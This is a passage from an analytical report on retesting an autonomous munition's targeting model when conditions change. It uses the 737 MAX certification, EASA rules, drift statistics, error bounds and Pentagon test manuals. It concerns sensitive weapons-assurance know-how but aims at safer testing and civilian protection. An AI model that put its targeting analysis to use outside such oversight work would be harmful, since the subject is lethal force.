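The 737 MAX is an important test of the changed product rule because it went through the whole process and still had a fatal flaw. Boeing applied in June 2012 to certify the airliner as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017.

The aircraft had new engines and a new software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for steep, tightening turns at high speed, then modified it to counter the nose's tendency to rise at low speed when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Christopher Hart, who chaired an international review of the certification, wrote that MCAS had evolved "from a relatively benign system to a much more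 aggressive system".

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). On both flights, MCAS activated and the stabiliser ended up far out of position.

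Boeing's safety analysis had relied on four assumptions about how crews would act. One, taken from FAA guidance, was that a pilot who felt heavy forces on the controls would take "immediate action" to relieve them, for instance by readjusting the stabiliser. The crews on the two flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the certification process may not have allowed for the conditions and workload they faced. Hart also questioned whether it accounted enough for several alarms sounding at once and pilots being startled.

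Pilots were also unlikely to know about MCAS, because its description had been dropped from the draft operating manual during certification. The FAA board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of MCAS either.

### What did the joint review find?

The review team came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. It concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product process, which worked well for separate changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, interactions between systems or human factors. Boeing had reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without checking closely enough that they suited the new one. As MCAS changed, Boeing did not consistently update the safety assessments, and nobody adequately reviewed the design assumptions. The documents the FAA received did not include an evaluation of MCAS as a complete function.

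The invalid-assumptions criterion was already in force, but it works only if someone rechecks the assumptions when the design changes. The assumption about pilots was especially easy to overlook because it came from the regulator's own guidance. An army could make a similar mistake if its standard test procedure assumed that an operator would notice a wrong target and stop the attack. Every munition tested under that procedure would then depend on the same unchecked assumption.

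The case also suggests that an outside regulator is not enough. The FAA had delegated a large share of the approvals to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. Its own office had too few experienced specialists and knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The review also noted reports of undue pressure on the Boeing employees. An independent office for weapons would need people who understand targeting models, and developers would have to tell it about every change.

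### What changed after the crashes?

Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add a procedure to the flight manual for dealing with a runaway stabiliser, but it let the aircraft keep flying. The procedure again depended on crews recognising the fault and responding correctly, and the second crash followed four months later. The FAA then banned the aircraft from flying in the United States. An army that responds to a revalidation trigger by restricting a weapon faces the same danger if the restriction relies on the assumption that has just failed.

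The FAA's summary of the aircraft's return to service (2022) lists three main faults in MCAS's design: it relied on a single sensor, could issue repeated commands, and could move the stabiliser too far. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors, act only once per event, and leave pilots enough control to raise the nose. Airlines also had to give pilots new training.

Reform of the changed product rule has been much slower. In October 2019, the joint review recommended that regulators evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew. Congress passed a law on aircraft certification in 2020, the FAA set up the advisory committee in 2024, and the committee delivered its addendum in 2026. A similar whole-system evaluation of the munition would test the new camera, the winter model and the operators' new instructions together, even if each had passed its own test.

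### How European regulators treat trained models

The changed product rule was written before aircraft makers needed to certify trained models. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is now writing rules for such models. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) describes assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". It suggests that authorities ask developers where that domain's boundaries lie and what the system should not be used for.

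The central document is the operational design domain, aviation's name for an operating envelope. It defines the conditions in which a trained model must work as expected and guides which data developers collect, so they have to write it before they train the model. An army that writes an envelope after testing may only be describing the data it already has.

The data must be complete and representative, according to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026). Complete data cover the combinations of conditions in the domain, and representative data follow the distribution that the domain prescribes.

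Completeness quickly becomes hard to achieve. Suppose the munition's domain has six vehicle types, five height bands, three kinds of light and three kinds of background. That makes 270 combinations, so the army's original test with 200 armoured vehicles could not have covered them all. If the army adds snow as an alternative to bare ground in every combination, the number doubles to 540. A handful of flights over one snowy field would leave most of the 270 new combinations without data.

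Representativeness covers a change that a list of terrain and weather would miss. If families return to a district, the test data may still contain every type of object in every kind of light but no longer match the mix of traffic there. Checking representativeness would reveal this only if the domain specifies the expected mix, which an army would have to estimate and keep up to date.

It is still unclear how developers should prove that they have met both requirements. *Coverage-Driven Verification* reports that no published process yet satisfies the two together. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or methods for reaching them. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, the report of a two-year research project on the problem funded by the European Union's Horizon Europe programme,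 proposes a way to select methods for checking data. An army could adopt the two requirements now, but it would not have a finished method for meeting them.

### Monitoring and extending the domain

EASA's September paper also recommends that authorities ask how developers and operators will detect and manage falling performance, data drift, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour after a system enters service. This goes further than the Pentagon's general duty to monitor, which does not specify what to measure. However, EASA's paper does not set a level of drift at which an operator must stop using a system.

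The paper also contains no separate procedure for extending a domain, though it lists change management among the evidence an authority needs. Under the two data requirements, a developer who adds snow to the domain must collect new data and verify the model again for the added conditions, because the old data no longer cover the domain. This applies even if the model needs no retraining. The summer results remain useful as long as the model's parameters stay the same. If the developer retrains the model, the summer tests must be repeated too.

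### The European rules and the industry standard in 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had still not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A second proposal is due to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

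The munition would fall into EASA's Level 3, advanced automation, in which a system may operate with little or no human intervention. EASA first covered this level in draft guidance released in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). Aviation's rules are therefore least developed for the systems most similar to an autonomous weapon.

Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have been writing a joint standard for aviation systems that use machine learning. The draft described in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) applies only to models that are trained on labelled examples and do not continue learning in service. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. As of August 2025, the two bodies aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE lists a supporting report with a target date of June 2027.

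The draft also excludes the most safety-critical functions. Engineers grade aviation software from A, for functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. The first edition excludes A and B because its writers want to limit the risk from an unfamiliar technology. The grades were not made for weapons, but a munition that dives on a tractor kills its driver, so by a rough analogy its targeting model would belong in A or B. Aviation, the industry with the most experience of certifying software, is not yet ready to offer a standard for trained models in such roles.

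### Time, investigation and an enemy

Certifying the 737 MAX took almost five years. An application to change an airliner's certificate is valid for five years, and the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee says that manufacturers can't complete many significant changes in that time. An army at war may have only weeks to revalidate a targeting model. It can do some of the slow work in peacetime, such as filming its own tanks in snow, but it can't film enemy camouflage that doesn't exist yet.

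Aviation authorities also publish what they learn from failures. Less than a year after the Lion Air crash, investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia had issued preliminary reports, and the joint review had spent two weeks with Boeing's certification records and published its findings. Other manufacturers and regulators could read these reports and findings. A munition, by contrast, usually destroys itself when it attacks, often on ground that the enemy holds, and the army may classify whatever evidence remains. Britain published a summary of its Tornado inquiry, but armed forces have no general duty to publish such findings.

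Airlines also know how many flights they make, so Hart could report one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. The equivalent count for a munition would have to include the objects it examined but did not attack.

The greatest difference from aviation is that an enemy adapts. Icing conditions don't change in response to an aircraft's protection, so an icing test can remain useful for decades. EASA's guidance includes cyber threats, but the first edition of the SAE and EUROCAE standard leaves out information security, which EUROCAE plans to cover in a separate report. An operational design domain can list the camouflage patterns that testers have tried, and the data may cover all of them, but enemy crews can then repaint their vehicles. For camouflage, the army would need to record the date of each test as well as the patterns, and treat any disguise that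 appears later as untested.

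## How much difference should trigger a retest, and how much testing is enough?

EASA does not specify how much drift should require troops to stop using a munition. To set that limit, an army needs a way to measure how much conditions in January differ from those in July, and it needs to know how many trials would show whether the difference matters. Statisticians have good measures of difference, but none of them shows how many tanks the munition will miss.

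### Measuring the distance between two environments

Suppose a reconnaissance drone has photographed the same fields 1,000 times in July and 1,000 times in January. Software reduces each picture to a few numbers, such as its average brightness or the features the targeting model computes internally. An analyst can then compare the July and January numbers in several ways.

A two-sample test calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if both sets of data came from the same source. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one measurement at a time, such as brightness, using the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 90 percent of July's pictures fall below a certain brightness but only 40 percent of January's do, that gap is at least 0.5. Another test, maximum mean discrepancy, compares many measurements at once.

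Companies often use a drift index instead. To calculate the population stability index, which comes from credit scoring, the analyst sorts the pictures into bins and compares the old share in each bin, *p*, with the new share, *q*:

PSI = Σ (*q* − *p*) ln(*q*/*p*).

With two bins divided at that brightness, the index is (0.4 − 0.9) ln(0.4/0.9) + (0.6 − 0.1) ln(0.6/0.1), or about 1.3. The usual alarm threshold is 0.2.

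The analyst can also train a classifier to tell July's pictures from January's, then test it on pictures not used in training. If it is right only half the time, it has found no difference. If it is nearly always right, the sets differ, and the pictures it classifies most confidently may show how. *Failing Loudly*, the 2018 comparison of shift detectors, found that such classifiers help characterise a shift and judge how harmful it is.

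These methods all require pictures from the new environment. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) describes a measure that needs only a list of conditions. The measure is the share of the new environment's combinations of conditions that are missing from the training data. Suppose the training data cover every pairing of three kinds of light with five height bands, but never over snow. In January there is snow in all three kinds of light and at all five heights. That makes 23 pairs of conditions (15 of light and height, 3 of snow and light, 5 of snow and height). The 8 pairs that include snow are new, which is 35 percent. The army could calculate this before anyone flies, and the new pairs show which tests are missing.

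A measure of distance is useful only if it doesn't raise an alarm when nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five detectors for 30 simulated days on income records that had not changed. With 50 records a day, the population stability index raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records it did so on fewer than two days, and with 300 on none. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged less than half a false alarm in 30 days at every batch size. When Singh shifted the ages in the records, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the change on up to 90 percent of days, while maximum mean discrepancy, with its default settings, detected almost nothing. An army that applied the commonly used population stability index to 50 pictures a day could order a needless retest every day.

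### The Ben-David bound

In theory, an army could turn a distance into a limit on the error rate. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that, for a model that sorts inputs into two classes,

ε_new ≤ ε_old + ½*d* + λ.

Here ε_old and ε_new are the model's error rates in the old and new environments, and *d* is the distance between the two environments' unlabelled data. The last term, λ, is the irreducible error, which is the lowest combined error any single model from the same family could achieve across both environments.

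An analyst can estimate this kind of distance with the classifier that separates old pictures from new. If the classifier misclassifies a share *e*₁ of the old pictures and *e*₂ of the new ones, the distance is 2(1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂). The distance is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 when it is always right. The bound uses a stricter version of the distance, which considers every pattern of disagreement between two models of the same family and is usually at least as large.

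In the army's original test, the munition made 36 errors on 1,200 objects, or 3 percent. Snow is easy to tell from wheat, so the classifier might misplace only 1 percent of each set of pictures. If so, *d* is 1.96, and half of that is 0.98, or 98 percent. The munition's error in January is then at most 3 + 98 = 101 percent, plus λ. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent in any case.

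Two more problems remain even when the environments are closer. The first is that the army usually cannot quantify λ without some labelled data from the new environment, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes. If an ally now drives the captured carriers described earlier, no single model that uses only pictures can classify them correctly both before and after the capture, so λ is large. The army could not detect this from the pictures alone.

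The second is that the full theorem adds a term for the limited number of pictures,

4√[(2*v* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/δ)) / *m*],

where *m* is the number of pictures from each environment, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and *v* measures how flexible the family of models is. Even for an unrealistically simple family with *v* = 1,000, with 100,000 pictures from each environment and δ = 0.05, this term is about 2, or 200 percentage points.

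Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, evaluated existing bounds of this general kind on image classification and found all of them vacuous. Much of the looseness came from terms that account for limited samples. Newer mathematical techniques made the bounds much tighter, but obtaining guarantees that are both tight and computable for neural networks remained an unsolved problem.

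Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, obtained usable limits on a model's error by adding an assumption. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the first on old data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. If the critic still disagrees little on the new data, the first model's error there is probably low. The resulting limit held in almost all of their image tests, even where accuracy had fallen by 70 percentage points. It assumes that, from old data to new, the first model's error rises no more than its disagreement with the critic does. That is plausible for ordinary photographs, but less so when an enemy is arranging the scene.

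### Large shifts can be harmless and small ones harmful

Larger distances between the old and new data do not reliably mean larger losses, so distance alone is a poor trigger for a retest. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested this link in *Severe but Harmless*, using two pretrained models that forecast road traffic. They compared weekdays with weekends, peak with off-peak hours, and one group of sensors with another, in three datasets. In seven of the nine comparisons, the models did as well or better after the shift, and in one dataset their error fell by as much as 54.7 percent. The largest increase in error, up to 29 percent, came at weekends in a dataset where weekends had the smallest measured distance of the three shifts.

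They traced this to how the models prepare their input. Each model first rescales recent traffic by that traffic's average and spread, so a weekend with half the usual traffic may resemble a normal period after rescaling, although the raw data differ greatly. The munition's software might similarly correct for brightness. A dull afternoon would then produce a large distance in raw pictures but hardly change recognition, while a slight change in the camouflage pattern could produce a small distance and change recognition a lot. Measuring distance in the model's internal features should help, but it can't reveal that a carrier has changed hands.

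The evidence is mixed. Bishi and colleagues cite a study that compared whole datasets and found a correlation above 0.60 between distance and the forecasting error of pretrained models. Distance may therefore be more useful for ranking very different theatres than for ranking conditions within one theatre.

Tests can also miss a change in the mix of objects. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated the *Failing Loudly* experiments with 1,000 images per test. Maximum mean discrepancy detected 60 percent of changes in the mix of classes on simple pictures of handwritten digits, but only 27 percent on small colour photographs. Variants of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did worse. If families return to a district and the share of tanks falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the army could miss a change that makes most of the munition's dives wrong.

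But with enough pictures, a test will find differences too small to matter. *Failing Loudly* reported a significant shift between the standard training and test halves of the handwritten digits, which are supposed to be a random split, but did not consider it worrying. One remedy, discussed in *USAD* (2026), a paper on detecting manipulated images, is to test whether two sets are close enough instead of identical. The army could measure how much its July pictures vary from day to day and raise an alarm only when the new pictures differ by clearly more than that. This would reduce needless alarms, but a small, harmful change would still pass.

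### Why unlabelled pictures cannot settle the question

No method can, in general, estimate the munition's accuracy from January's pictures alone, although doing so would save the work of identifying each object. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new unlabelled data, accuracy in the new environment can be determined only if some further assumption fixes how pictures relate to labels there.

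Suppose January's pictures contain 100 pale, box-shaped lumps, and the model labels every one a tank. The model is right every time if the lumps are tanks under white netting, and wrong every time if they are haystacks under snow. If nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two cases, any calculation based only on the pictures gives the same answer for both.

An analyst can get around this problem by assuming a particular kind of shift and reweighting the old results, by type of image for covariate shift or by class for label shift. But Garg and colleagues give an example in which both assumptions fit the same unlabelled data and imply different error rates, so a method that is correct under one assumption gives the wrong error rate if the other holds.

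Collecting more unlabelled pictures doesn't help either. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this point about a related problem, where more unlabelled data describe the new inputs more precisely but can't be used to tell which process produced the labels.

### How well do label-free estimators work?

The proof shows that no method always works, but an estimator could still be useful for the shifts an army usually meets. The simplest one averages the model's confidence, so an average of 0.9 becomes an estimate of 90 percent accuracy. Garg and colleagues use old labelled data to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of pictures below it equals the known error rate. The share of new pictures below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate. On their image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to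 four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

Later work has improved on it for some tasks. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjust confidence separately for each class, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Across 6,572 test settings, their tool reduced estimation error in real-world classification tasks by 43 percent compared with the best earlier methods. They focus on changes in how pictures are taken, such as a different scanner, so their results apply better to a new camera than to a new population.

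*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* reports the most relevant recent test. The researchers took eight detectors, each trained on part of a recording of about a minute from a coastal radar in China, and applied them to 70 other recordings made over three days in calmer and rougher seas. When the detectors only had to separate targets from sea clutter, five standard estimators of their error rate were off by 27 to 32 percentage points, on a measure that gives mild and severe failures equal weight. The estimators were worst where the detectors failed most, because the detectors' confidence stayed high. Two new estimators were off by only 3.8 and 2.2 points, but their errors rose to 9.5 and 6.2 points when the detectors also had to distinguish four types of target.

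These results are impressive, but the new estimators assume that the proportions of targets and clutter stay as they were in training. In the munition's original test, one object in six was an armoured vehicle. Suppose the munition flies over a district with no tanks and correctly flags nothing. The simpler of the two calculations compares 0 percent flagged with the expected 17 percent and gives an error rate of about 17 percent, although the model made no mistakes. In other districts, a change in the mix could offset the effect of real errors on the estimate and hide them.

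Detecting objects in a wide scene is also harder to assess than classifying images. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025) argues that measuring input shift isn't enough for detectors, whose performance also depends on object size, clutter and occlusion. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) compared 12 label-free measures and found that confidence-based measures worked well on some image datasets but less well on others for certain models.

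Some researchers try to detect only harmful shifts, meaning those that make a model less accurate. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, briefly retrain part of a model to contradict its original predictions on new data while staying correct on old data. This is easier when the shift is harmful. On 14 datasets, their detector matched or beat the alternatives on harmful shifts and raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones. However, their proof that the method works covers only extreme shifts, and the proof's condition did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where they checked it.

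Another approach is to plant known answers in the new data. Mobile networks already have these, because phones transmit reference signals that the receiver knows in advance. Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, hid some of these signals from a model and measured how well it reconstructed them. In simulations, the resulting alarm met its false-alarm target in 113 of 135 cases, and in 128 after better calibration. An army could similarly park a few of its own tanks and lorries, some under netting, where the munition's camera will pass over them. But the test has to measure the error that matters when the model is used. When Darabi and colleagues chose between methods by reconstruction error alone, the network lost 33 to 39 percent of its data blocks on one test schedule, compared with 16 to 17 percent for a conventional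 method.

The army should therefore treat a low label-free estimate of the model's accuracy as a good reason to restrict the munition until someone has checked it. A high estimate is only weak evidence that the munition is safe, because most of these methods overestimate accuracy when errors are high.

### How many trials does a test need?

When testers fly the munition's camera over known objects, each tractor, lorry or shed the model examines counts as one trial, so they don't have to launch a munition for every trial.

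If the true false alarm rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent, the army needs a test that a munition with a rate of exactly 1 percent would pass at most 5 percent of the time. This means 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, which requires at least 299 trials with no false alarms. More generally, if there are no errors in *n* trials, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this approximation to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens.

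Allowing false alarms makes the test longer. The army needs 473 trials to support the same claim with one false alarm, and 628 with two. A stricter limit on the false alarm rate also requires more trials. In the earlier example where only 1 percent of objects were tanks, the rate had to fall to about 0.1 percent for 90 percent of flags to be right. Showing that takes 2,995 trials without a false alarm.

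The same arithmetic casts doubt on the munition's original approval. The contract required 90 percent recall, and the munition found 184 of 200 armoured vehicles, or 92 percent. A munition whose true recall was exactly 90 percent would do at least that well about one time in five, so the test was too small to show that the munition exceeded the requirement. The false-alarm result was stronger, because 20 false alarms in 1,000 trials give a 95 percent upper confidence limit of about 2.9 percent, just under the contract's limit of 3 percent.

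The number of trials grows quickly when the army wants evidence for each set of conditions. Four terrains, four seasons, three sensors and three population densities make 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations. If each combination needs 299 clean trials, the army needs 43,056 trials in total.

Even a good munition would be unlikely to pass all 144 tests. If its true false alarm rate were 0.1 percent everywhere, ten times better than required, it would still have a 26 percent chance of at least one false alarm in any set of 299 trials. It would fail in about 37 of the combinations by chance. To avoid rejecting good munitions, the army would have to allow a few false alarms per test and run more trials.

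The trials also have to be independent, so repeated pictures of one tractor don't count as separate trials. Different objects filmed on the same flight also share the same light, weather and camera settings. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number by 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of objects per flight and ρ is how strongly their results correlate. With 200 objects per flight and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is almost 11. The army would then need about 3,300 objects on 17 flights to match 299 independent trials. Using more flights with fewer objects on each would reduce the total number of objects needed.

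Finding out that a munition is bad takes far less work. If snow has raised its false alarm rate to 10 percent, a test of 30 trials has a 96 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. A newly arrived brigade could run that test in a day. Several false alarms would be enough reason to stop using the munition, but a clean result would show only that the rate was probably below 10 percent.

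### What can reduce the number?

The table compares ways to cut the 43,056 trials. Each one replaces measurements with an assumption.

| Approach | Clean trials | What the army has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 144 combinations | 43,056 | Trials are independent |
| Count earlier evidence as 100 clean trials in each combination | 28,656 | The earlier conditions resemble the new ones |
| Test 16 combinations that include every pair of conditions | 4,784 | No serious failure needs three conditions at once |
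| Pool all combinations in one test | 299 | Only the average matters |

A designed experiment is the most efficient option if testers can choose the conditions. They can select 16 of the 144 combinations so that every terrain is tested in every season, every sensor at every population density, and so on for each pair of factors. These tests would expose a thermal camera that fails in snow, but they could miss a failure that occurs only when that camera is used in snow near crowded roads.

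Pooling is much riskier. A single test of 299 objects spread over all 144 combinations would give each combination about two trials. A munition that mistook half of all objects for tanks in one combination and none elsewhere would have an average false alarm rate of only 0.35 percent and would pass about one time in four. A compromise is to fit a statistical model in which each terrain, season, sensor and density has its own effect. This requires estimating 11 quantities instead of 144, but it assumes the effects combine in a regular way. Losses grew unevenly in Shaya's radar experiments, which is a reason to check that assumption with some extra flights.

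Earlier test results reduce the number of new trials needed when the old and new conditions are alike. In a Bayesian calculation, the army starts with a belief about the false alarm rate and updates it with each trial. If it treats its summer results as equivalent to 100 clean winter trials, it needs only 199 more in each combination. But the army has to choose the number 100 by judgement, and in doing so it partly assumes what the test was meant to find out, which is whether the summer results hold in winter.

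Statisticians disagree about how cautious to be. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) favours using all the available information openly, because deliberately pessimistic limits can mislead when people use them in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns that pessimism accumulates when people combine several 3/*n* limits. This would happen if an army multiplied the upper limit for false alarms by the upper limit for the chance that civilians are nearby. These are good reasons not to plan a campaign around worst-case numbers alone. But an armed service that wants its weapon approved has an incentive to weight old results heavily, so someone else should set the weight before the new test begins.

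Simulation can supply thousands of trials overnight, including rare conditions such as a blizzard at dusk. But the army has to assume that the simulator reproduces whatever the model relies on, which may be a texture that was not drawn accurately. Testers can check this by simulating some flights they have already made. If the model makes the same mistakes on the same kinds of object, the simulation deserves some weight in similar conditions. It deserves less if only the overall error rates match, because different mistakes can produce the same rate. The safest use of simulation is to find combinations of conditions in which the munition fails, so that testers can fly those first.

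### What should the munition have to achieve?

The number of trials needed depends on the standard the munition must meet. An army can set a fixed limit on errors, require the munition to do no worse than it did in the approved environment, or require it to do no worse than people do under the same new conditions.

A fixed ceiling on the false alarm rate is the easiest to test and explain. A limit of 3 percent, for example, is the same in wheat and in snow. But the same error rate produces many more wrong attacks where targets are rare. The army could instead limit the share of attacks that hit the wrong object and calculate the false alarm rate each district requires. That protects civilians better, but it requires an estimate of local traffic, and the false alarm limit changes whenever people return.

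Under the second standard, officials can keep their original judgement about acceptable risk and ask only whether the model performs worse in the new environment. They have to allow some margin, since no finite test can show that two rates are exactly equal. Suppose the munition has a false alarm rate of 2 percent in both places, and the army wants to rule out an increase of one percentage point. It needs about 2,400 non-targets in each environment to have an 80 percent chance of passing at 95 percent confidence. Officials should always compare the new environment with the one they first approved, because small losses could otherwise add up over several moves. The FDA similarly compares a changed device with the version it last cleared.

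This standard also carries over any mistake in the first approval. If officials accepted a 2 percent rate because the test area was an evacuated front line, matching that rate in a busy farming district doesn't show that the model is fit for use there.

The argument for comparing the munition with human observers is that snow makes recognition harder for both. If the munition finds 80 percent of tanks in snow and trained observers find 70 percent with at least as many false alarms, a rule that bars the munition may lead the army to use something worse. A fair comparison requires the same pictures, the same time to decide and the same balance between misses and false alarms. Testing both on the same objects also requires fewer trials, because only the cases where one is right and the other is wrong help show which is better.

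But a person who can't tell a barn from a tank in a blizzard may decide not to fire. If testers force observers to label every picture, they remove that option and make the munition look better than it is. Observers should be able to answer "don't know", and the comparison should count the wrong attacks that the observers and the munition would each have made. The standard also depends on who the observers are, since a drone operator with a clear view and several minutes will set a much higher one than an artillery crew firing at a map reference.

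Missed targets and wrong attacks may call for different standards. A missed tank mainly hurts the army, which can reasonably accept lower recall in snow if its other weapons would do no better. A wrong attack on a tractor harms the driver just as much even if a human observer would have made the same mistake, so there is a stronger case for a fixed limit on wrong attacks. If the munition can't meet that limit in a snowstorm, the army can still use it on clear days.

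## Can the limits be written down in advance?

A rule that allows the munition on clear days but not in a snowstorm works only if the brigade can tell the two apart before launch and knows what to do when the weather changes. An army can write rules like this in advance for many of the changes that degrade recognition. It can't foresee every change, so it also needs a default rule for conditions it didn't list.

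### What makes a limit usable?

Before a launch, the brigade can easily check some conditions in the envelope suggested earlier for the munition, such as the date, the camera and whether visibility is above five kilometres. It can't check whether the tanks are camouflaged, because it is sending the munition to look for tanks that nobody has located, but it can check whether anyone has recently seen camouflaged tanks in the area.

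"Open cropland" is also hard to check, because officers may disagree about what counts. They are less likely to disagree about a limit on the share of the search area covered by buildings, trees and water, measured on images less than two days old.

Each limit also needs to be supported by test results. If visibility was at least ten kilometres on every test flight, the minimum should be ten kilometres, because nobody knows how the munition performs at five. A range needs testing between its ends as well as at them. The Department of Defense warns that standard test designs assume performance changes smoothly between the tested conditions, so they tend to make trained models look more predictable than they are. It suggests adding tests that search for failures between those conditions, using each result to choose the next test.

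A list of separate ranges can also hide untested combinations. An envelope with six conditions has 64 combinations of extremes, since each condition can be at the low or high end of its range. The army may have tested the munition in haze and under a low sun, but never in both at once. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing suggests checking whether the test data lack combinations of features that occur where troops will use the system. An envelope could include a short list of these gaps.

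Finally, someone has to decide in advance what happens when each limit is crossed. The Department of Defense gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that needs no supervision on clear roads. If it detects a construction crew, it pulls over and signals a control room, and a remote operator steers it past the roadworks before it resumes driving itself. The munition's rules could similarly require a person to confirm each target whenever conditions fall outside the tested range.

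### How long should the list be?

The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems lists dozens of factors that testers may need to consider. Weather factors include temperature, humidity, cloud, rain, wind, visibility and the angle of the sun. Terrain factors include vegetation, buildings, snow, colours and how surfaces absorb heat. Other factors are civilian vehicles, pedestrians, wildlife, friendly forces not taking part, and whatever the enemy does. The Pentagon estimates that these could easily produce billions to trillions of combinations.

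An envelope that limited every factor would be too restrictive to be useful. If it had 20 independent conditions and each held on 95 percent of days, the brigade would be inside its envelope on only about 36 percent of days. With five such conditions, it would be inside on about 77 percent. The army therefore has to choose the few conditions most likely to change the munition's errors.

Testers can easily overlook a condition that never varied during the original tests. In one of the guidebook's examples, the military needs to use an autonomous vehicle in the United Kingdom that was designed for American roads with full markings. An envelope of "paved roads, daylight, dry weather" would fit both countries, but traffic in the United Kingdom drives on the other side, and nobody testing in America would have had a reason to write down which side traffic used. Before moving a weapon, an army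 should therefore check the existing list and ask people who know the new place what is different there.

### What does Pentagon test guidance require?

DoD Directive 3000.09 does not require an approval to list the conditions tested. The Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, in force since December 2024, comes closer. It requires testers to define the "operational space", the range of conditions in which troops will use the system, and to justify their conclusions about performance across that whole range. The test strategy must also include model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended use and its measured performance in relevant conditions.

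The manual also requires the program manager, who runs the weapon's development and purchase, to write a plan for maintaining the weapon after fielding, including the criteria that will trigger new operational tests. The test strategy must identify which performance measures testers will need to recheck because of new sensors, new data or a changing threat. Testers must also support ways to disengage a fielded system, or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode, if it performs badly.

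These requirements fill part of the gap that the directive leaves. But the manual provides no criteria, so one program manager could write "snow on the ground" and another "a significant change in the environment". It also doesn't explicitly require that the criteria reach the brigade. It does require testers to evaluate how well users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. Testers of the munition could therefore ask its operators what it will do over snow.

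The manual followed criticism that the Pentagon lacked such rules. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI. The Pentagon's operational test office had not yet published formal guidance on AI either. Federal News Network, reporting on the same study, said the Air Force had built its test system to examine physical weapons at set points before fielding. If revalidation is triggered during a campaign, testers must be available then.

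The National Academies also recommended a short operational test before the military fields any substantive update to an AI system that can produce lethal effects. Testers could use a realistic simulation and would match the amount of testing to the size of the change. This advice covers software updates, but an army could apply the same principle to a new operating environment, with a brief check for a slightly hazier valley and a full test for a city.

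Quick checks are becoming more practical. One developer working on Project Maven cut the time to evaluate a model from months to hours, according to the study. However, such evaluation tools mostly measured a vision model's accuracy separately from the rest of the system. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also cautions that technical measures may not reflect performance in operations. The munition could score well on January images but still miss tanks because its search pattern takes it above a layer of cloud.

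The brigade may also have to do the checking itself. The National Academies noted that many forward units lack the fast data links needed to send pictures home for retraining and retesting. Those units would need computers and trained people in the field.

### Five possible responses

For the munition, the mildest response is to continue as before. This applies when no trigger has occurred.

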